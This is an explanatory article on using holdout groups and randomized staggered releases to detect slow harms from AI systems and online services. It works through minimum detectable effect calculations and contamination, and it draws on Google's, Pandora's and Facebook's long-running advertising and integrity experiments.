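# Holdout groups and randomized model releases as ways to trace harm to AI systems

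## What a holdout group is and what it can detect

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people whom a company or researcher keeps on an older version of a system, or off the system entirely, for months or years while everyone else uses the current version. Because the group is chosen at random, a lasting difference between its members and everyone else points to the system as the cause. Internet companies use holdout groups to learn how advertisements, notifications and recommendations affect people over long periods. The same method applies to AI systems, whose harmful effects, if they have any, may take a long time to build up.

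Suppose a company replaces a chatbot for all 100 million of its users on the same day in March. By December, more of those people are sleeping badly. The new chatbot might be the reason, but so might a recession, a popular new game or the time of year. All of these reached the same people over the same months, so comparing December with February cannot separate their effects. Attribution means working out how much of an observed outcome a particular system caused, and it is not possible here because there is no one still using the old chatbot to compare them with.

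Slow harm is the hardest to detect because it builds over months or years, too gradually to appear in a test of ordinary length. A position paper, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), argues that focusing on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents may miss harm that accumulates as large numbers of people use AI every day. The paper calls for careful causal inference and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. It draws on social media research for mechanisms to check, such as feedback between a person's behaviour and what a system then produces, which a chatbot's memory of its user may strengthen.

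### Tests, holdouts and staggered releases

The standard method is the A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two or more versions of a product and compares what happens to them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. According to the paper, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and in a survey of 13 organisations cited in the paper, most lasted two weeks or less. The company then picks one version and gives it to everybody, including the comparison group.

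A two-week test can miss most of a slow effect. Participants in the workshop said that when a social platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of daily users can take around a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows along a simple exponential curve, it reaches only a little over a quarter of that size in two weeks. Companies therefore use surrogates, short-term measurements that predict a long-term outcome, such as clicks this week as a guide to visits in half a year. The participants thought simple surrogates were often good enough for a launch decision, since effects rarely change sign. But a company has to run at least some long experiments to check a surrogate, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

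A holdout group stays in place after the decision to launch. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn sometimes withholds a new feature from around 5% of users for more than a month to see whether its effect lasts. It adds that most such holdouts end without anyone learning anything, because nobody decided beforehand what question to answer. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* gives 1–5% of users as typical and describes withholding a whole series of new features from the group.

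A cumulative holdout is a group exempt from every change made in a period, and it measures the combined effect of those changes. This is useful because the results of separate tests do not add up. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* explains that ten changes that each raised a measure by 1% need not raise it by 10% together, since one feature may cancel the effect of another or be credited with behaviour that an earlier feature had already changed. Spotify has seen changes that each tested well have a negative effect in combination.

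How a company analyzes a holdout group affects whether it can detect slow harm. Spotify (2020) described creating a new holdout every quarter and running a single test on it when the quarter ends. In the version taught in Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluations*, half of the held-out users then receive all the quarter's changes at once, and the company compares them with the other half for three to four weeks. This randomized comparison measures the combined effect of the changes, but only during those users' first month with them. To measure how a quarter of living with the changes affected everyone else, the company has to compare the holdout with the general population of users while the holdout is still in place.

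A staggered randomized release gives a new version to randomly chosen groups at different dates, and the later groups serve as the comparison until they start. In the notation of *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (2025), each cluster of people (a school or an office, say) is randomly assigned a starting date from the set {1, 2, …, *J*, ∞} and stays on the new version once it has started. A cluster assigned ∞ never starts, so it is in effect a holdout group. If no cluster can be assigned ∞, the design is what medical researchers call a stepped wedge, in which everyone eventually gets the treatment. The comparison then lasts only until the last group starts. If six groups start a month apart, the first group gets at most five months' head start on the last, so a harm that takes two years to appear will never show up as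 a difference between exposed and unexposed people.

Most large software releases are gradual in some way, but an ordinary phased launch is not a randomized experiment, because the early users are not chosen at random. They may be volunteers for a trial version, paying customers, or residents of one country, and they differ from later users in ways that could produce the outcome under study. Analysts can still compare how the outcome changes over time in the two groups, but they must assume parallel trends, meaning that without the release the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both.

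Random dates make the parallel-trends assumption safe and allow more precise estimates. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, reanalysed a training programme in Chicago that police officers had started on random dates. The original study reported large falls in complaints and the use of force, but Roth and Sant'Anna found a statistical error. After the correction, a standard method that relies on parallel trends could not rule out a fall in complaints of up to 33%, while a method that made full use of the random dates ruled out any fall above 13%.

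Some gradual releases pick their early users at random. LinkedIn releases a new feature to a small percentage of users and then to larger percentages, in four steps that average about six days each, according to Xu and colleagues. This is a staggered randomized release in form, but everyone has the feature within about a month.

### Why random assignment permits attribution

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) uses bookshelves to illustrate the problem with ordinary comparisons. A study might find, year after year, that people with healthy gums own more bookshelves. The likely reason is that people with more money and education tend to own more books and to see a dentist more often, not that shelves protect gums. Social position is a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. AI use has confounders too. People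 who talk to a chatbot for hours a day may have been lonelier to begin with, in which case their loneliness is poor evidence about the chatbot's effects.

Each person has two possible outcomes, one with the new system and one without it, and nobody can observe both. An analyst can adjust only for the confounders that she knows of and has measured. But if a lottery decides who gets the system, the groups are on average alike in income, loneliness and everything else, including characteristics that no one thought to record. The analyst can then use the holdout group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened to the others without the system.

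"On average" matters here. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, break the result of a trial into two parts, which in simplified form are:

measured difference = average effect of the system + chance imbalance between the groups

Randomization makes the imbalance zero only on average, over many hypothetical repetitions of the draw, so a single draw may well put too many poor sleepers on one side. Deaton and Cartwright see the real value of randomization as providing a basis for calculating how large the imbalance is likely to be. It will usually be tiny in a group of a million, but in a group of a few hundred it can be large enough to hide the effect.

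The guarantee also fails if something after random assignment links group membership to other causes of the outcome. For example, held-out people who find a way to switch to the new version are not a random selection. The usual remedy is to compare the groups as they were originally assigned, even if some people later switched.

People who leave the service are a harder case. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an experiment in which the search engine Bing showed more advertisements. Many users abandoned Bing because of them, so a later comparison was biased towards those who had put up with them. This bias can hide harm, because the people a system hurts most may be the first to stop using it, and a company that tracks only active users will lose them from its data. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of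 Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that this is especially a problem in long experiments, where such losses may affect the result more than the change being tested. Larsen and colleagues put the loss at more than 75% of users when a site recognises people only by browser cookies.

### The smallest harm a holdout group can find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment of a given size is likely to find. Two conventions fix what "likely" means. The experiment should have 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, and it should use a 5% significance level, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Under these conventions

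$$\text{MDE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

where SE, the standard error, is the typical size of the chance imbalance. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect has to lie about another 0.84 beyond that point if 80% of estimates are to clear it. (The research organisation MDRC, in MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, uses the nearly identical figure of 2.83.)

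For an outcome that a person either has or does not have, and that affects a share *p* of people, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_h} + \frac{1}{n_e}\right)}$$

with $n_h$ people in the holdout group and $n_e$ people exposed to the new system. This is the general formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, written for a yes-or-no outcome.

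Suppose a harm ordinarily affects 1 person in 1,000 over the period of study, and a company with 100 million users holds out 1% of them. Then *p* is 0.001, $n_h$ is 1 million and $n_e$ is 99 million. The standard error is 0.000032 and the minimum detectable effect is 0.000089, or about 9% of the ordinary rate. If the new system raises the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1.09 in 1,000, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With a holdout of only 10,000 people, the minimum detectable effect is 0.00088, so the rate would have to rise by nearly 90% for the company to have the same chance of detecting it.

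The exposed group is so large that it contributes almost no noise, so for a rare outcome the smallest detectable rise is roughly 2.8 divided by the square root of the number of cases expected in the holdout group. At one case per 1,000 people, a holdout of a million people would have 1,000 cases, and the smallest detectable rise would be 9% (2.8/√1,000). A holdout of 10,000 would have ten cases, and the smallest detectable rise would be 89% (2.8/√10), though the formula is only approximate with so few cases. Spotify's example of a holdout, 2% of 10 million users, has 200,000 people and so 200 cases, enough to detect a rise of 20%.

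By the same shortcut, even a large holdout can be too small to detect harms that are rare or affect only a small group. If teenagers made up 5% of the million, they would contribute 50 cases, and a harm confined to them would have to raise their rate by 40% to be detectable. An outcome that affects 1 person in 100,000 would yield ten cases in the full million, as few as the holdout of 10,000 yielded for the more common harm.

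A longer holdout can also detect a smaller rise in a rare harm, because cases keep accumulating. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 per year, a holdout of a million has about 38 cases after two weeks, enough to detect a rise of 45%. After a full year, it can detect a rise of 9%. Measures of everyday website activity benefit less from extra time. Xu and colleagues found that for almost all of LinkedIn's measures, the gain in precision from running longer shrank drastically after one week. A long holdout also gives the harm more time to develop than a short test of the same size does.

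Enlarging the group improves detection slowly. To halve the smallest rise it can detect, the company must hold out four times as many people. Even splitting all 100 million users into two equal groups, which gives the most precise comparison possible, would lower the detectable rise only to 1.8%. Larsen and colleagues give a commercial example of the same limit. A retailer with annual revenue of $50 billion would need 9.2 billion people in each of two groups to detect a 0.02% change in weekly spending per visitor, a change worth $10 million a year.

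A 9% rise among 99 million exposed people means about 8,900 additional cases. With the holdout of 10,000, the smallest detectable rise means around 88,000. A company could truthfully report that its holdout showed no significant harm while the system was injuring tens of thousands of people, so readers need to see the minimum detectable effect beside the result.

A holdout can still detect effects smaller than the minimum detectable effect, but it is less likely to. MDRC points out that an estimate about 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect is already statistically significant, so the holdout of a million might well detect a rise of 6 or 7%. If the true rise is 4.5%, half the minimum detectable effect, the chance of a significant result is roughly three in ten.

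### When the effect reaches the holdout group

A holdout comparison assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on which version other people have. This is often doubtful for AI systems, since a person without the new chatbot still reads what others write with it. Contamination is any route by which the system's effects reach the comparison group and shrink or distort the measured difference.

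Let *τ* be the true effect, the difference between a world in which everyone has the system and a world in which nobody does. If a share *c* of that effect reaches the holdout group, its members experience *cτ* while the others experience *τ*, and the measured difference is

$$\tau - c\tau = (1-c)\,\tau$$

The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the difference one hopes to find, so when that difference shrinks to (1 − *c*) times its original size, the sample must be 1/(1 − *c*)² times as large. J-PAL gives the same rule for trials in which some people don't get the treatment they were assigned, or get one they weren't assigned. If only half of the treatment group takes up a programme and nobody in the control group does, the trial needs four times as many people as it would with full take-up.

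| Share of the effect reaching the holdout group (*c*) | Measured rise when the true rise is 20% | Sample needed, relative to no contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 5% | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 2% | 100 times |
| 1 | 0 | no sample is large enough |

In the running example, at *c* = 0.5 the company would have to hold out about 4 million people to detect the same effect it could detect with 1 million at *c* = 0. At *c* = 0.9 it would have to hold out 100 million, which is every user it has.

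The effects of past exposure can persist after a person stops using the system. This carry-over shrinks the difference between the groups in much the same way. Someone who used a chatbot for two years before entering the holdout group may keep the habits or damage that came from it. Only a holdout group that starts before the system's launch avoids this.

Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. Larsen and colleagues describe auctions in which a change leads one group to bid higher. That group wins more, so the comparison group loses more, and the gap between them overstates what would happen if everyone had the change. A comparison would similarly overstate the benefit of an AI tool that helped some job applicants at the expense of others.

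### Harm to individuals and harm to a society

Some harm stays mostly with the person who uses the system. If a chatbot keeps its users up at night, held-out people sleep as before, so *c* is close to zero and a large enough holdout group will reveal the effect. Other harm spreads through things everyone shares. If machine-written text degraded the news, or if employers stopped hiring beginners because software did their work, people in the holdout group would read the same news and apply to the same employers. *c* would then be close to 1, and the two groups would differ very little even if the harm were large.

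Research on social media already faces this problem. Scholars disagree about whether the mental health effects measured in individual trials are large enough to support the claim that social media has damaged the mental health of a generation. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) distinguishes a local intervention, which changes social media use for some individuals, from a global one, which changes it for a whole society. Their effects may differ for several reasons, including that distress spreads between people and that institutions adapt to a technology most of the public uses. A trial can therefore find that quitting alone has a small effect even if everyone quitting together would have a large one. Economists make a similar distinction between partial equilibrium, where a change is too small to affect the rest of the economy, and general equilibrium,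 where the rest of the economy changes too.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) goes further and predicts that individual trials of social media are systematically biased towards zero, so many of the field's null results may be artifacts of the method. The dilution rule makes this plausible, but a null result is still not evidence of harm. A serious harm with *c* = 1 and a harmless system would both produce a measured difference of zero, and no analysis of an individual-level holdout by itself can tell them apart.

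Researchers can recover part of the missing effect by holding out whole groups of people who influence one another, such as schools or towns, so that most of the spillover stays inside the group. This reduces precision because people in the same group resemble each other. J-PAL's correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per group and *ρ* is the correlation between members of the same group. With 50 people per group and a correlation of 0.07, the minimum detectable effect roughly doubles.

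For large groups, even a tiny correlation matters. Suppose the company draws its million held-out users from ten towns of 100,000, and the ordinary rate of the harm varies between towns by about a third, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.0001. The variance is then eleven times as large, and the smallest detectable rise goes from 9% to about 30%. With only ten towns, the true figure would be somewhat higher.

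Towns also trade with each other, share a labour market and vote in the same elections, so harm that spreads in these ways would still reach the held-out towns. Detecting it would take a larger untreated population, perhaps a country without the system. But countries aren't randomly assigned to go without it, so other differences between them would again confound the comparison.

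## Advertising experiments at Google, Pandora and Facebook

Google, the music service Pandora and Facebook have each run long experiments to learn how advertising affects users over time. Advertising suits this method because a company can change the number of ads a person sees without changing the rest of the service. Users can also react slowly, while extra ads bring in revenue immediately. Someone who sees too many ads may gradually stop looking at them, or use the service a little less each month and eventually leave.

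Only Facebook's experiment used a holdout group in the strict sense. Google and Pandora ran A/B tests, but Google kept people in the same groups for months, and Pandora did so for nearly two years.

### Google: measuring what users have learned

Google earns money when people click ads on its search pages. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied how people's willingness to click changes with experience. They call a growing tendency to ignore ads "ads blindness" and the reverse "ads sightedness". If Google puts more ads on the page, clicks rise at first because there are more ads to click, but blindness may erode the gain over the following months.

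The learned change is hard to measure while the two groups are still seeing different ads. A group with more ads on the page will click more for that reason alone, and this direct effect is often much larger than the learned one. It also shifts with the season and with every other change Google makes to its ad system. In a companion article, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, the three researchers write that they found it basically impossible to adjust for these shifts with a statistical model. They changed the experiment instead:

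1. Both groups see the same ads for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group then gets the changed ads, typically for about three months, while the other keeps the ordinary ones. Everyone stays in the same group throughout.
3. Both groups go back to seeing the same ads. Any difference in clicking that remains must come from what people learned in step 2.

Suppose that in step 3 the ordinary group clicks on an ad in 10% of searches and the group that used to see more ads clicks in 9.5%. Both groups now see identical pages, so the earlier months of extra ads have made people 5% less likely to click.

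Step 3 measures carry-over, which is a nuisance in most experiments but was the outcome that Hohnhold and colleagues studied. The same design could test whether a chatbot has a lasting effect on its users. After six months, researchers would give both groups the same version and check whether the groups still differ.

The drawback is that the answer comes only at the end. Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment to track the learning as it happened. Every day, Google drew a new random set of users from a large pool of people who almost always saw ordinary ads, and showed them the changed ads for that day only. These users and the long-exposed group saw the same ads that day, but only the long-exposed group had been seeing them regularly. The difference in clicking between the two groups therefore measured how much the long-exposed group had learned so far.

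The researchers plotted these daily differences for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and flattened out, and an exponential curve fitted reasonably well. Such a curve has the form

$$L(t) = L_\infty\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right)$$

where *L*(*t*) is the learned change after *t* days, $L_\infty$ is the eventual change and *k* is the speed of learning. The ten curves had different end points but shared one value of *k*. This is convenient, because once a company knows *k* it can stop an experiment early and calculate where the curve is heading. If people complete half of their learning in 60 days, for example, they complete about 65% of it in 90 days, so a 6.5% fall in clicking after 90 days implies an eventual fall of 10%. The calculation relies on the curve keeping its shape after the experiment ends. If a second,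 slower reaction sets in after half a year, a three-month study will contain no sign of it.

#### Deleted cookies

Google usually recognised the people in its experiments by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in a browser. People who delete the cookie get a new one at their next visit and, as Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains, may land in a different group. In a long experiment, some people in the group with more ads will therefore have spent the previous months seeing the usual number, which makes the effect of continuous exposure look smaller than it is. Google can avoid this by analysing only old cookies, but that limits the study to people who rarely delete them, and they may react differently from others.

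People whose cookies end up in both groups are not a random selection. *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* examines an experiment on retargeted ads, which are shown to people who have visited an advertiser's website. People with cookies in both groups were more engaged and spent more than those with cookies in only one.

Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that long-lived cookies explained their long-term effects, a possibility that colleagues and readers had raised. Ad quality predicted how people's behaviour would change, and they thought a fault in the cookies would hardly track ad quality. They also found that larger changes in the ads had larger effects. These are good reasons to believe that the learning was real, but they are weaker evidence of its size, because mixing between groups would shrink all the estimates and leave the pattern intact. Pandora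 and Facebook largely avoided this problem by assigning people by user account.

#### From experiment to decision

A three-month study is too slow for a company that changes its ads constantly, so the researchers built a model to predict the learned change instead of measuring it each time. They had very little data to build it on, because each long study supplied only one data point. The model worked for a fairly wide class of changes to the ad system, but the effects of changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict. The quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked on mattered most. Hohnhold and colleagues measured it by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to.

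In 2011, Google responded to these results by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. The effects of ad load (the number of ads shown) were especially strong on smartphones, and Google cut the load on mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, and they call it misguided to think that more ads mean more money in the long run.

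Google's interests matched its users' in this case, because annoyed users clicked less and Google lost money. The company therefore had a reason both to run the study and to act on it. A company has less reason to look for a slow harm that leaves revenue unchanged or raises it.

### Pandora: 21 months of different ad loads

Pandora plays free music interrupted by audio ads. Between June 2014 and April 2016, it gave randomly chosen groups of listeners different numbers of ads. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the experiment in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, using data on about 34 million people.

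The experiment had nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, and a control group of 10% who kept the ordinary schedule. The nine groups covered every combination of 3, 4 or 6 breaks an hour and 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break (1.5 meant alternating between one and two). When new listeners signed up, Pandora assigned them to the groups in the same proportions. It introduced the changes over six weeks in case a sudden jump in ads was jarring.

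Listeners heard fewer ads than the schedule allowed, because Pandora did not always have an advertiser for a slot. Pandora also changed the schedule only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The group with the lightest ad schedule heard 2.7 ads an hour, the control group heard 3.6, and the group with the heaviest schedule heard 5.0.

Each additional ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1% and the number of days people listened by 1.9%. The relationship was nearly linear across all the groups. How Pandora divided the ads into breaks made little difference, although listeners slightly preferred shorter, more frequent breaks.

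The weekly differences in listening between groups grew for a year and mostly stabilised only after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues calculated, for each month, what they would have concluded had the experiment stopped then. The estimated reduction in listening from a 1% increase in ads rose from about 0.02% at the start to 0.07% by the end, so an experiment of a month or two could have underestimated the eventual effect by a factor of three.

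In a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) again found that listening took over a year to settle, while decisions to buy a subscription settled in less than six months. The right length for an experiment therefore depends on the outcome being measured, even when the people and the change are the same.

A longer test also needs fewer people. If the effect after a year is three times the effect after a month, and listening varies as much from person to person at both times, a one-month test needs nine times as many listeners as a one-year test to detect the effect. Pandora's sample was large enough that the standard error of its main estimate was 0.12 percentage points, which puts the minimum detectable effect at about 0.3%. With a hundredth as many listeners, still more than 340,000 people, the minimum detectable effect would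 have been 3.2%, and the experiment would probably not have detected the 2.1% fall.

#### Listeners who left

Goli and colleagues split the decline in listening into three parts: 40% came from people who no longer listened at all in the final month, 42% from remaining listeners using Pandora on fewer days, and 18% from shorter listening on the days they used it. The researchers could do this because they kept counting everyone who had entered the experiment, including those with zero hours.

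Listeners' responses to ads also varied by age. For each additional ad per hour, listeners aged 18 to 24 were 0.33 percentage points more likely to leave and only 0.09 points more likely to buy the ad-free subscription. Among those over 55, the two increases were nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.21 points. Goli and colleagues suspect that older listeners had more money to spend and that younger ones knew more alternatives.

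#### What Pandora would have concluded without the experiment

Most companies and nearly all outside researchers have to study slow effects without random assignment. Goli and colleagues used Pandora's data to test directly how well that works. They applied standard methods for estimating causal effects to the 18 million people in the control group, whose ad loads differed for ordinary commercial reasons, and compared the estimates with the experiment's results.

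| Method | Change in listening hours per additional ad an hour | Change in days of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier use | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Comparison using advertisers' demand for different ages and cities | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Same listeners before and after | −6.6% | −2.4% |

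(The last method covers only people who were already listening before the experiment. For them the experimental figures were −2.3% and −2.1%.)

Every method overstated the fall in hours, and the more elaborate ones did worse than the simple comparison. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad, so someone who listens all day uses up the available ads and then hears mostly music. Long listening therefore lowers the ad load, which in the data looks the same as a low ad load causing long listening. Adjusting for age or postcode does not separate the two effects.

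The experiment showed that hearing more ads made people more likely to subscribe, by about 0.14 percentage points for each additional ad per hour. Within the control group, however, people who heard more ads were less likely to subscribe, and adjustment strengthened this correlation. It could easily be mistaken for an effect of the ads, since a bad experience of the free service might put people off the paid one.

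The usual measures of statistical precision did not reveal the error. With 18 million people, the margins of error were tiny, so an analyst would have reported a wrong answer with great confidence. Comparisons of heavy and light chatbot users carry the same risk.

The experiment's estimates may be too small, because listeners could escape the extra ads by moving to a desktop browser and could talk to people in other groups. Goli and colleagues think these effects were minor. Their agreement with Pandora barred them from discussing what the results implied for the company's policy, so they published no full comparison of the revenue from extra ads with the cost of losing listeners.

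### Facebook: a group without ads

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes how Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads since 2013. When someone opens an account, Facebook uses a calculation on the new user ID to assign that person at random to see ads in the newsfeed, the main list of posts, or not to see them there. People in the group without newsfeed ads may still see a few ads elsewhere, such as in videos. The assignment is permanent, and new users keep joining both groups.

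Facebook uses the group to monitor whether its systems are running as expected, according to Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) in the working paper of the same title. It did not create the group to study its users' welfare. In slides for a talk, Collis and colleagues write that they "stumbled upon" the group and that its members do not know they are in it. Facebook had 2.9 billion users at the time of their 2022 study, so the group had about 14.5 million members.

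Some of these people may have seen ads in their newsfeed before the group existed, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they never have. The median participant in the 2022 study had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, but the group started in July 2013, according to the trial's public registration, Brynjolfsson (2025), *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Many participants had therefore joined at least two years before it started. Any lasting effect of ads from those years is probably small after nearly nine years without them.

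#### Paying people to leave for a month

The researchers wanted to know whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. People tend to answer carelessly when simply asked how much they value a free service, so the researchers offered them money. In March and April 2022, Facebook showed a survey invitation to users in 13 countries. Each participant received one take-it-or-leave-it offer, chosen at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100, to stop using Facebook for a month.

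The offers were real for a small random share of those who accepted, which gave people a reason to answer truthfully. Someone who would need at least $40 to give up Facebook for a month gains by accepting $50 and loses by accepting $30, and she can't get a better price by answering differently. Facebook emailed 381 people their offers, and 113 of them stayed off the site for the full month and were eligible for payment.

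Brynjolfsson and colleagues then estimated the median valuation, the amount at which half of the users would refuse. They fitted a curve for the probability that someone refuses an offer of a given size:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(\text{offer}))}}$$

$\beta_1$ is negative because fewer people refuse larger offers. The probability is one half when the exponent is zero, so the median valuation is $e^{-\beta_0/\beta_1}$. The researchers let both coefficients differ between people with ads and people without, and weighted the answers to represent all users in each country.

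The final sample had 53,083 people, of whom 13,436 were in the group without ads. The median valuation of Facebook was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25 for users who saw ads. The minimum detectable effect was $3.18 a month, about 10% of the median valuation.

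Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people may not mind the ads much, or that they may dislike some ads but benefit from others that help them discover products. The survey results fit both explanations. Under the second, ads could still harm some people, as long as others gain enough to balance them in the median.

#### How precise is the null result?

The study's minimum detectable effect of $3.18 per user per month was only 10% of Facebook's value to its users, but it happened to equal Facebook's average monthly revenue per user in early 2022. The study could have missed a loss to users nearly as large as everything Facebook earned from them. If ads lowered the median valuation by $1 a month, a study of this size would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of finding a significant difference. A loss of $1 a month for each of 2.9 billion users would total about $35 billion a year.

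Low participation in the survey limited the precision. The group had about 14.5 million members, but fewer than one in a thousand took part. To detect a $1 difference, the researchers would have needed roughly ten times as many participants, or more than half a million people.

People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them, a clear difference in data that Facebook records automatically. Ads may send people to other websites or replace posts that would have held their attention longer. But both groups valued Facebook about the same, so time spent is a doubtful guide to how much a service is worth to its users.

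If ads had already driven away the most annoyed users, the survey would have missed them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of this. People in the group with ads had been on Facebook slightly longer, by a median of 11 days, and the result stayed statistically insignificant when the researchers added imaginary long-standing users with extreme valuations to even out the groups.

Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had done so during the research. An independent experiment gives some reassurance. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension, which removed 82% of the ads for one group. Over six weeks, those people spent 6% more time on Facebook, and their valuation of it did not change. The effect on use remained stable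 for about 13 more weeks.

This is close to the effect of nine years without ads, after allowing for the ads that the extension missed. A few months may therefore have been enough to show the long-term effect on time spent on Facebook, although they were not enough at Pandora. The two services differ in many ways, and nobody could have known in advance that a few months might be enough for Facebook. The independent study also covered only desktop browsers, and up to half of the participants in some groups had dropped out by the end.

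Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also tested the effect of ad quality. For a second group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Clicks on ads fell, and time on Facebook fell by 13% in the long run. Google's researchers had also found that people's reactions depended heavily on how relevant the ads were.

### What the group without ads cannot show

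The Facebook comparison estimates what happens to one person who stops seeing ads while everyone else continues to see them. Removing ads for everybody would have wider effects, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention changes to the range of products on sale, their prices and the content available on Facebook. They cite research suggesting that when digital advertising in the United States became less effective, markets became more concentrated and prices rose. The comparison doesn't measure these effects because someone in the group without ads pays the same prices and has the same choice of products as everyone else.

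Advertising's effects on other media also reach both groups. If advertisers move their budgets from newspapers to Facebook and a local paper closes, people in both groups lose the paper. Critics also argue that dependence on advertising leads social media companies to favour divisive or misleading posts that keep people scrolling. Whether or not they are right, Facebook builds one service for both groups, so people without ads still use a service that advertising has shaped. In the notation of the previous section, *c* is close to 1 for all these effects, and neither a larger group nor another nine years of the experiment would reveal them.

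The comparison can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled the number of ads, because the holdout group sees almost none and everyone else sees the normal number. Facebook also did not vary how much personal data it used to choose the ads, which many of the proposed regulations concern. Collis and colleagues add that a full account would have to include what people buy after clicking on an ad and what advertisers gain.

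The published studies also cover very few outcomes. Facebook had maintained the ad-free group for nearly nine years before the researchers ran their survey, and they report only how much people value Facebook and how long they spend on it. They do not report whether people without ads spent less money, felt better or encountered fraud less often. Researchers could use the group to help answer these questions, but only if Facebook allowed it.

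### What the group costs Facebook

A rough estimate of the revenue Facebook gives up each year needs only the size of the group and the average revenue per user:

$$0.005 \times 2.9 \text{ billion users} \times \$3.18 \times 12 \text{ months} \approx \$550 \text{ million}$$

The revenue figure comes from Meta's accounts for the first quarter of 2022, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues report them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put advertising at over 97% of Meta's revenue, which reduces the estimate to about $540 million.

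This estimate assumes that the group's members would have brought in as much as the average user, which is reasonable because Facebook chose them at random. It also assumes that the first quarter was typical, but advertisers often spend more before Christmas, so the true figure for a year may be higher. The estimate is inflated, however, because it ignores revenue from the few ads that members still see outside the newsfeed. More importantly, it treats all the money that advertisers would have spent on these 14.5 million people as lost, when advertisers can spend much of it on reaching other Facebook users. If half of it moved this way, the cost would be about $270 million a year.

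The cost also depends on where the users live. Facebook earned $16.10 per user per month in the United States and Canada, five times the world average. On the same assumptions, a year without ads for a million users there would cost about $190 million, compared with $38 million at the world average.

Few holdout groups would be this expensive, because few withhold what the company sells. When a company keeps people on an older version of a product, it loses only the difference in revenue between the versions. If a new chatbot earned 2% more per user than the old one, a 1% holdout would cost 0.02% of revenue, or $2 million a year for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

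## Facebook's group with fewer content-quality controls

Facebook's ad-free group gets a service with fewer interruptions than everyone else's. Another of the company's holdout groups got a worse service. In an experiment called the minimal integrity holdout, Facebook switched off many of the controls that push clickbait and other low-quality posts down the newsfeed, but only for a random group of users. ("Integrity" is the company's word for its work against harmful and deceptive content.)

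Facebook's recommender system gives each post a score and puts the highest scores at the top. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, explain that the core of such a score is typically a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do, often with hundreds of further adjustments. In simplified form:

$$\text{score} = w_1\,P(\text{click}) + w_2\,P(\text{comment}) + \dots - w_q\,P(\text{clickbait})$$

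The last part is a quality term, which lowers the score of a post that looks like clickbait, however likely the user is to click on it. Facebook had other quality terms that drew on fact-checkers' labels, paid reviewers' ratings and the amount of traffic a website attracts on its own. Facebook removed many of these terms for the holdout group. Removing the clickbait term and one called "adsfarm", aimed at pages that exist mainly to carry ads, had the biggest impact.

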